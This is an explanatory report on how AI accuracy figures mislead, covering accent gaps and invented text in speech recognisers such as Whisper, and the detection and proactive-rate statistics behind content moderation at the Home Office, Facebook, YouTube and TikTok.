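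Liang and Wassink surveyed a larger group between 2023 and 2025. Their 215 participants included Black speakers in Atlanta, Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach and Native American speakers in Tucson. When software misunderstood them, 83% repeated themselves and 50% said they stopped using the technology. All the participants used voice technology regularly, so for many "stopped" probably meant giving up on that attempt. One participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

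Even so, their expectations were high. About 54% expected the software to understand them correctly 75% of the time, and another 28% expected it to do so always. If these answers refer to words, the systems of 2020 would have met the 75% standard for the average white speaker in the audit by Koenecke and colleagues, with about 81% of words right, but not for the average Black speaker, with about 65%. For the average Black speaker, these expectations would have been too high by at least ten percentage points. The comparison is loose, because participants might have been thinking of whole commands, and "expect" can mean what people think they deserve as well as what they predict. Liang and Wassink did not ask where the expectations came from, so it is unknown whether accuracy figures influenced them.

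### Text that nobody spoke

Most transcription errors replace a word with one that sounds similar. Whisper can also produce whole sentences that nobody said. It has one part that analyses the sound and another that writes the transcript word by word, much as a chatbot writes an answer. If the recording contains little clear speech, the second part tends to produce fluent text anyway.

In 2024 a team led by Allison Koenecke, who had also led the 2020 audit, ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for aphasia research. People with aphasia have difficulty with language, usually after a stroke, and often pause for a long time between words. Zolkepli (2026) summarises the results in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described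 violence or falsely implied that someone had authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

One per cent of 13,000 is about 130 transcripts, of which about 50 would contain something harmful. They would barely change an average error rate. Suppose a program transcribes 100 clips of 20 words each and gets 8% of the words wrong. If it also adds an invented ten-word sentence to one clip, the word error rate rises only to 8.5%. A buyer would probably not notice the change, but a doctor might act on the invented sentence.

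Word error rate can't be calculated for silence because it divides errors by the number of words spoken, so standard tests consist of speech. Whisper's large-v3 version gets only 3.5% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a common test made from audiobooks. Zolkepli also gave it 42 clips of quiet background noise, and it wrote words for 26 of them.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found the same fault on a larger scale in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. When they ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 sound files without speech, it produced text for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching", probably because Whisper had been trained on subtitles from online videos. In a smaller test, the rate rose from 12% for ten-second clips to 62% for thirty-second ones.

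A newer or larger model isn't necessarily safer. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) found in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 76% of clips in a collection of city sounds, compared with 12% for a much smaller version.

The simplest remedy is to remove silence and other non-speech audio before transcription. Barański and colleagues tested this by adding noise before or after recordings of speech and using a separate program to cut it out. The share of transcripts with detectable inventions or endless repetitions fell from 21% to 0.2%, and the word error rate fell from 105% to 8%. They also tried searching the finished transcripts for phrases Whisper often invents and deleting them, but a filter can't safely delete "thank you", because patients do say it.

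Training a model not to invent words can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper that its developers had trained on noise for this purpose. It wrote words for 9% of clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for large-v3, but it recovered only 41% of phrases that people had really spoken, compared with 70%. Zolkepli got better results by training Whisper on both noise and recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. His best version wrote words for 2% of the quiet clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without a voice.

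*CrisperWhisper* (2024) introduces another modified version of Whisper and reports a test of it on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke's team had analysed. The modified model produced no harmful inventions, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the model would transcribe other patients.

### Use in healthcare

Whisper remains popular despite these faults. Zolkepli, who works for the Malaysian company Scicom, reports that people download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Developers have also trained several newer models on Whisper's transcripts, usually after filtering out the invented text. He argues that such models never learn from those mistakes and can invent text as Whisper does.

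Alabbad and Alhoshan reviewed 19 studies from 2022 to 2025 that combined speech recognition with language models in healthcare, and ten of them used Whisper. The most common purpose was paperwork, such as turning a consultation into a clinical note. The studies reported that this cut documentation time by 30% to 90%, which explains much of the appeal for doctors. But most studies judged the transcripts by word error rate, and few systematically tested whether the systems worked equally well for different groups of patients.

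A language model can make a transcription error harder to catch. If the transcript contains an invented symptom, the model may put it into a well-written note, where it looks like everything else. A doctor who checks the note soon after the visit might remember that the patient never mentioned it. Someone who reads the record a year later could discover the error only by checking the recording, if the hospital had kept it.

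### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Speech software has improved a lot, and in *Connecting the Dots* (October 2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether newer systems had closed the gaps between speakers. They ran 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight datasets of accented English. The systems came from Alibaba, Carnegie Mellon University, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and none of the developers had used these datasets in their own evaluations. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, but one dataset covered accents of the British Isles.

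For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues calculated:

gap = word error rate for the worst-served accent − word error rate for the standard accent

The standard accent was southern British English in the British dataset and mainstream American English in the others. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap in error rate between the standard accent and the accent with the most errors ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers in the British dataset, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

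The gap narrowed significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. On one of them, a set of scripted sentences, even the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. On the other, the British dataset, the gap grew again with the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was about the average for the whole period.

Progress was uneven partly because some new systems did worse than older ones, usually by a larger margin for the worst-served accents. On one set of short sentences, when a later system did worse than an earlier one, the error rate rose by an average of 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for mainstream American speakers. The largest increase was 65 points, between a version of Whisper and a 2023 Meta system designed to cover many more languages.

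Metzger and colleagues think developers overlook such setbacks because they seldom test for them. Of the 61 evaluations on English datasets that developers reported for these systems, only 12 used a dataset that accounted for accents. Mainstream American English was always included. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, for example, had an error rate of about 5% on a prominent public leaderboard, but it did 6.7 points worse than an earlier version of Whisper with Cantonese speakers on one dataset, and 10.1 points worse than another version with Nkore speakers.

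Metzger and colleagues deliberately compared the worst-served group with the standard one, so most other groups with accents would have had smaller gaps. The averages also include weak systems from 2021, although some of the latest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech. The comparison mixes developers with different aims, so a customer who stayed with one company's product might have seen steadier progress. With only 16 systems, a correlation with release date has to be fairly strong (about 0.5) to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a slow improvement. It is good evidence that the gaps did not reliably close by themselves up to 2025, but it includes no system released in 2026 and provides little evidence about African American English.

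Training a recogniser on speech in a particular dialect can help it transcribe that dialect. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using software to pick out recordings in that dialect and training a recogniser on them, which cut the recogniser's relative gap between African American and mainstream American English by 39%. But the benefit may not carry over to recordings from other sources. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on the interviews with Black speakers, its average error rate on other parts of those interviews fell from 34% to 27%. On the Princeville documentary, the retrained version had an error rate of 82%, compared with 29% for the original Whisper.

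Developers would therefore need recordings from many places and kinds of equipment, and many speakers seem ready to provide them. In the survey by Liang and Wassink, 76% of participants were willing to give voice samples to improve the software, and 7% refused.

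## Content moderation: detection rates and what they measured

A platform can count the hateful or violent posts its moderation software catches much more easily than the ones the software misses, because it has no record of the posts it never found. From 2018, the British government and Facebook both quoted impressive detection figures to the public and to lawmakers. The figures were mostly true, but they did not show how much harmful material was getting through, which was what people wanted to know.

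### The Home Office tool

On 13 February 2018 Britain's Home Office announced software for finding propaganda videos from Islamic State, which the British government calls Daesh. The announcement, *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, said the tool could detect "94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy" and that only 50 out of a million randomly selected videos would need a person to look at them. The Home Office had paid ASI Data Science, a London company, £600,000 to develop the software.

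The 94% and 99.995% figures refer to different sets of videos. Cluley, in *UK Government announces tool to detect and block extremist videos*, quotes a BBC report in which the company explained that the software typically flagged 0.005% of non-propaganda videos. On a site with five million uploads a day, that is 250 videos. The 99.995% is therefore the tool's specificity, and the 94% is its sensitivity. Four years later, in techUK's *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), the developer, by then called Faculty, called these rates the "true negative rate" and "true positive rate".

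Neither number is the share of flagged videos that are really propaganda, which depends on how much propaganda people upload.

| Propaganda videos per million uploads | Caught | Missed | Harmless videos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 94 | 6 | 50 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 50 | 95% |

If only 10 videos in a million were propaganda, software that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, slightly more often than the tool.

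Cluley, a computer security writer, raised the base-rate problem on the day of the announcement. He warned that the tool would wrongly flag hundreds of videos a day on one large site, and that small companies would not have the staff to check flagged videos. The second worry seems overstated, because sites with fewer uploads would also get fewer false alarms. A site with 50,000 uploads a day would get two or three false alarms a day, and a few reviewers could probably check even the large site's 250.

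Whether anyone checks the flagged videos matters a great deal. The Home Office suggested building the propaganda-detection tool into the upload process, so that most propaganda videos would never reach the internet. If a site blocked every flagged video without human review, and 10 uploads in a million were propaganda, about five out of six blocked videos would be harmless.

The Home Office disclosed that the developers had trained the model on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos, but not how many videos they had tested it on. By the 3/n rule, they would have needed to test about 60,000 harmless videos with no false alarms to show that the false alarm rate was probably below 0.005%. Randomly chosen uploads also include few news reports about Islamic State, which are among the easiest videos to mistake for propaganda. The company claimed its software could tell the two apart, but asked the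 journalists it briefed not to publish the details in case they helped people evade the software. This also made the claim harder for outsiders to check.

Press coverage was wide and not always accurate. The Home Office (2018) listed reports by the BBC, Sky News and six national newspapers. Business Insider claimed in the headline of *The UK government has developed AI* that the software could block 99.99% of ISIS propaganda videos, which would mean missing one video in 10,000 rather than the six in 100 it actually missed. Flood (2018), in *Government claims it’s used AI to solve the extremist video problem*, applied the 94% to all of Daesh's "online activity", although the tool examined only video. Charlie Winter, who studied extremism at King's College London, pointed out in the Associated Press' *UK unveils new technology to fight extremist content online* (2018) that video was a small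 part of what Islamic State produced.

On a visit to Silicon Valley, Home Secretary Amber Rudd presented the tool as proof that companies could do what the government was asking. Asked in an interview whether she would force them to use such technology, she replied, "We're not going to rule out taking legislative action if we need to," according to PoliticsHome's *Government could force social media giants to adopt new anti-extremism technology*. She added that she preferred an industry-led forum. The figures became part of an argument for compulsion within hours of publication, though she did not commit to a law.

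Faculty reports that law enforcement has been the tool's main user, and that the major video platforms built their own systems. The tool may well be more useful to the police than to upload sites. If a tenth of the videos an investigator collects are propaganda, more than 99.9% of the tool's flags would be correct at the advertised error rates. The real figure would probably be lower, because the investigator's other videos would look much more like propaganda than the average upload does.

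### Zuckerberg's testimony in 2018

Two months after the Home Office's announcement, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before two committees of the US Senate. Most of the questions were about the misuse of personal data, but Senator John Thune asked how Facebook distinguished hate speech from legitimate political argument, especially when it relied on AI for detection.

According to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress, Zuckerberg called hate speech one of the hardest problems for AI, because identifying it depends on nuances of language and most people on Facebook don't use English. He was optimistic that AI tools would handle some of those nuances within five to ten years. Until then, he said, there was "a higher error rate than I am happy with". He contrasted hate speech with terrorist propaganda, where Facebook's AI flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaida content "that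 we take down" before any human saw it.

Facebook's 99% figure covered only the ISIS and Al Qaeda posts it removed. If Facebook took down 1,000 such posts, its software had flagged 990 of them before any user did, but Facebook might have missed ten others or ten thousand. Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* omitted this qualification and reported that Facebook's algorithms already found and deleted 99% of the two groups' propaganda.

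The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that tracks extremist groups, objected the same day, saying it still regularly found such content on Facebook. It called Zuckerberg's claims false in the title of its statement, *CEP On Facebook Senate Hearing*. Its examples are evidence against the version in Scientific American, but they don't contradict what Zuckerberg said, which could be true no matter how much propaganda Facebook had missed.

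Zuckerberg referred to AI about 23 times in five hours, by The Washington Post's count. But he also told the senators that more than 20,000 people would be working on security and content review by the end of the year, so he was not claiming that software could do the job alone. A senator who listened closely could tell that Facebook did not have hate speech under control, but could not tell from his answer how much terrorist content remained on the site.

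### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. According to Fortune (2019), executives from Facebook and YouTube had told Congress over the previous two years that they were investing heavily in AI that would find and block violent videos before anyone saw them.

Facebook's software did not detect the live broadcast of the New Zealand terrorist attack. According to the company's account, as set out by Just Security, fewer than 200 people watched live, none of them reported it, and the first user report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it ended. Rosen (2019) reports in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, after people had viewed it about 4,000 times.

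Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, explained that AI needs thousands of examples to learn what to look for. As Good Morning America reports, he said this had worked well for nudity and terrorist propaganda, of which Facebook had plenty. It had few videos of real shootings filmed by the shooter. In this extreme form of distribution shift, a system could catch nearly all of Islamic State's videos and still miss an attack that looked nothing like them.

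Once Facebook had the video, it had to stop people from uploading it again. It made a fingerprint of the original, called a hash, so that its systems could recognise visually similar copies. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, over 1.2 million of them at upload, according to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019). Screen recordings were harder to match, so Facebook began comparing the sound as well. It also shared more than 800 visibly different versions with other companies.

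Of the copies Facebook removed, its systems stopped about 80% before anyone could see them. The other 300,000 or so were posted before Facebook removed them. The 80% is again a share of what Facebook found, so it leaves out copies that nobody caught. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes versions that were still on the site a year later.

Hany Farid, an adviser to the Counter Extremism Project, complained in the group's *Facebook’s Much-Touted Improvements to Remove Extremist Content Fail* that Facebook's AI had "failed when it counted most." The attack shows that the 99% figure for terrorist propaganda did not indicate how well the software would detect this kind of video. A single attack can't establish an error rate, though, because nobody knows how many other violent broadcasts the software had stopped. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained in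 2021 show that Facebook's AI still could not consistently identify videos filmed by a shooter.

### How the proactive rate reached 97%

Facebook published its first report on how it enforced its rules in May 2018, covering six kinds of content, from spam to hate speech. In Facebook (2018), the company invited readers to "judge our performance for yourself". The number it later promoted most for hate speech was the proactive rate:

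proactive rate = posts found before a user reported them / all posts acted on

Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put the detection rate for hate speech at 23.6% in late 2017. The rate reached 80.5% two years later and 97% at the end of 2020. Facebook (2021) presented this rise as evidence that technology was delivering the progress "our world demands", at a pace rarely seen in systems of that size.

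In March 2021 Zuckerberg testified again, before the House of Representatives. Congressman Tom O'Halleran asked what Facebook had done to increase the number of posts its reviewers could handle. Business Insider reports that Zuckerberg replied that AI, not people, did more than 95% of the company's hate speech removals. His reply did not answer the question, and it claimed more than the figure showed. The figure was Facebook's proactive rate, which counts posts the company found before a user complained, even if a human reviewer then decided to remove them.

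Facebook's own researchers estimated how much hate speech the company caught. Their estimates became public in autumn 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents.

- In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for just 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform.
- In March 2021, the month of Zuckerberg's testimony, another team put the share at 3% to 5%. For content that broke the rules on violence and incitement, it was 0.6%.

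Both estimates appear in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reprints the opening of The Wall Street Journal's report. The engineer also doubted that Facebook could get beyond 10% to 20% in the near future without a major change of strategy.

A proactive rate of 97% and a removal rate of 4% can both be correct. Suppose people publish 100,000 hateful posts, and each would get ten views if nobody intervened.

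| What happens | Posts |
|---|---|
| Software finds the post first and deletes it automatically | 4,000 |
| Software finds the post first and a reviewer deletes it | 850 |
| A user reports the post and a reviewer deletes it | 150 |
| The post stays up | 95,000 |

If Facebook removes 5,000 of 100,000 posts, and its software found 4,850 of those 5,000 first, the proactive rate is 97%. Automatic deletion covers 4,000 of the 100,000 posts, or 4% of the potential views. The proactive rate doesn't count the 95,000 posts that stay up, so it would still be 97% if there were a million of them.

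The rate can also rise when moderation gets worse. If Facebook acted on only 50 user reports instead of 150, it would leave another 100 hateful posts online, but its proactive rate would rise to 99%. If it acted on 1,500 reports, it would remove far more hate speech, but the rate would drop to 76%. Something like the first case seems to have happened in 2019, when, according to the documents, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal reported that this inflated the apparent success of Facebook's AI in its public statistics.

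Facebook's 94% figure was the share of removed hate speech that it had found before any user complained. Even critical coverage confused this with the share of detected hate speech that Facebook removed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021), which carries The Washington Post's summary of the documents, said Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. A reader would conclude that Facebook left the other 6% up.

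### Facebook's reply

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, argued that critics were using the wrong measure. Rosen, in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He wrote that the company had consistently described another number as the most important:

prevalence = views of hate speech / views of all content

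Prevalence had fallen from 0.10–0.11% in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. Rosen attributed a significant part of the drop to better AI. He also defended the low rate of automatic deletion. Facebook deletes a post automatically only when its software classifies it as hate speech with very high confidence, because a lower threshold would also remove posts by people condemning hate speech or describing their experience of it. When confidence is lower, Facebook may show the post to fewer people, send it to a reviewer or stop recommending the group it came from.

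This answer has merit. In the example above, suppose the software flags 50,000 of the remaining 95,000 posts as possible hate speech and halves the number of people who see them. Views of hate speech fall by 250,000, more than six times the number that automatic deletion prevents, while the removal rate stays at 4%. The internal estimates might also understate what deletion achieved, depending on how the researchers made them. A post that software deletes at once gets no views, so an estimate based on actual views would leave it out.

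In a Bloomberg report that the Daily Maverick republished, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone made the narrower objection that the low figure covered only automatic removal, not posts that Facebook showed to fewer people or took down after human review. His objection fits the estimates of 2% and of 3% to 5% in the Journal's account. It fits less well with another internal document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, whose writer estimated that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech posted and called even this "an optimistic estimate". Facebook declined to disclose how much hate speech it was showing to fewer people, so outsiders could not tell how much difference this made.

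Prevalence measures how much hate speech people see much better than the proactive rate does. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who looks at 200 posts a day would see one hateful post about every ten days. Across all users, however, a low prevalence can still mean a large number of views. When prevalence was about twice as high, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, estimated that Facebook's daily users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*).

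Prevalence is also an average, and the same documents suggest that it hid large differences between countries. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had five million monthly users, a review found that the company acted on 0.23% of hate speech. For India, researchers wrote that much anti-Muslim content was never flagged because Facebook lacked software to detect it in Hindi and Bengali. Users in either country could have seen far more than five hateful posts in 10,000 without changing the worldwide figure much. Facebook's own staff also decided which sampled posts counted as hate speech, so outsiders had to trust their judgement. Rosen noted that the company had committed to an independent audit of its figures by the accounting firm EY.

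Haugen accused Facebook of misleading investors and the public. On hate speech, the record is more mixed. Facebook published prevalence every quarter from 2020 and defined the proactive rate correctly in its reports. Yet when a member of Congress asked about moderation, Facebook's chief executive gave the more flattering number and left out the estimate his own researchers were making that month.

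### Harmless posts that software removes

The debate about Facebook mostly concerned harmful posts that went undetected. YouTube's experience in 2020 provided evidence about the opposite mistake, removing videos that should have stayed up. In March, the pandemic sent many of its human reviewers home, and the company let software remove more videos without human review. It removed more than 11 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. In August, the company said it had knowingly accepted lower accuracy to catch as much harmful content as possible.

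Uploaders appealed about 3% of those removals, and YouTube restored roughly half of the appealed videos, up from about 25% the quarter before. At least 1.4% of all the removals were therefore wrong. The true share was probably higher, since many people don't bother to appeal, but it was presumably well below half, because people whose videos clearly broke the rules had less reason to try. In September the Financial Times reported that YouTube was giving more of the work back to human reviewers. Its software was fast enough to replace them, but the company was not willing to keep making that many mistakes.

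Such mistakes affect some users more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined collections of tweets that researchers widely used to train moderation software. Paid workers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and they were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Programs trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. They were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in the dialect, or by people who identified themselves as African American, as tweets by others. A program trained on one collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in a style associated with white users.

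An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed all of this, because the same workers supplied the labels used as correct answers. A program that copied their misjudgements would score well. Sap and colleagues showed that the workers could do better. When told which dialect a tweet was probably in, workers were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

The study's two main limits are that software guessed each tweet's dialect from its words and that the programs were the researchers' own, not a platform's. The study is good evidence that biased labels produce biased software, but it can't show how often Facebook or Twitter wrongly removed Black users' posts.

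### Scanning private messages in Europe

False alarms matter even more when software examines private messages and may report people to the police. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could require messaging services to scan for images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. The proposal's impact assessment relied on figures from the software's makers. Microsoft had reported 88% accuracy for a tool that detects grooming. Thorn, an American nonprofit, had reported that its image software could be set to 99.9% precision and would then find 80% of the abuse images in a data set.

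"Accuracy" and "precision" both meant positive predictive value here. The Commission explained the 88% by saying that 12 of every 100 flagged conversations would prove innocent when checked. The Home Office had left out this ratio, which is closer to what a citizen would want to know. But the figure applies only to data with a similar share of abuse material.

Suppose Thorn's figures came from a test in which half of 20,000 images showed abuse. The software would find 8,000 of the 10,000 abuse images and wrongly flag about 8 of the others. If it then scanned a million private pictures, of which 10 showed abuse, it would find 8 and wrongly flag about 800. Only about 1% of the images it flagged would show abuse, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed. These proportions are invented, but private messages surely contain a far smaller share of abuse images than any practical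 test does.

This calculation applies to software that judges new images. Most detection so far has relied on matching hashes of known images, as Facebook did with copies of the Christchurch video, which produces far fewer false alarms. Even so, Germany's federal police found that nearly half of the roughly 205,000 reports of suspected abuse material they received in 2024 did not involve a crime under German law. Some of those reports may have been correct under the law of the reporting company's home country, so the share is not a software error rate, but it is a better guide to the burden on police and innocent users than a developer's test.

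EU governments agreed in November 2025 on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and let companies keep scanning voluntarily. Privacy and the security of encrypted messages mattered at least as much in that debate as error rates.

### Moderation since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that in December 2024 the company removed millions of posts a day, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The proactive rates published since 2018 could not have shown this, because a post that Facebook's software found first counts towards the rate whether or not it broke the rules. Meta kept using automated detection for illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism and child exploitation, but for lesser violations it would mostly wait for users to complain.

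Meta reported in May that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly, from between 0.06% and 0.07% to between 0.07% and 0.08%, and violent and graphic content had also become somewhat more common. One would expect this trade-off from any change to a cut-off. Users who thought Meta removed too much and users who thought it removed too little could both find support in these figures.

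Even as mistakes became less common overall, some were still very harmful. In the summer of 2025 the BBC reported on people whose Instagram accounts Meta had shut down after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Some lost businesses or years of photographs, and several got their accounts back only after journalists contacted the company. Even a program with the Home Office tool's specificity of 99.995% would wrongly accuse about 145,000 people if it checked the 2.9 billion who used Facebook in 2021. A good appeals process may therefore help wrongly accused users more than another small gain in accuracy.

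Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still includes the proactive rate, along with prevalence, appeals and restored posts. The number of restored posts gives some indication of how often the company is wrong, but it excludes mistakes that nobody challenged.

Other companies have used similar figures while replacing staff. In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk as it moved work to other countries and to AI. It said that automation removed more than 85% of the content TikTok took down for breaking its rules. Like Zuckerberg's 99%, this is a share of what the company removed. It can't show whether the moderators had been catching the posts that software missed, which someone would need to know to predict the effect of losing them.

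Companies can now also use large language models, which can apply a written policy to a post without needing thousands of labelled examples for each new rule. This could help with the problem that Rosen described after Christchurch. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), from the advertising technology company Zefr, compared several of these models with trained reviewers at identifying videos that advertisers would want to avoid. The reviewers were more accurate than every model but cost about 40 times as much. Advertisers' preferences differ from a platform's rules, and the models of 2026 are considerably stronger than those in the study.

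In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested whether seven systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree about hate speech. They used more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, and disagreed more about some groups than others. The sentences had no official labels, so the study measured consistency, not accuracy. But for many sentences, either some of the systems were wrong or there was no single right answer, and in the second case no accuracy figure could settle which system a platform should use.
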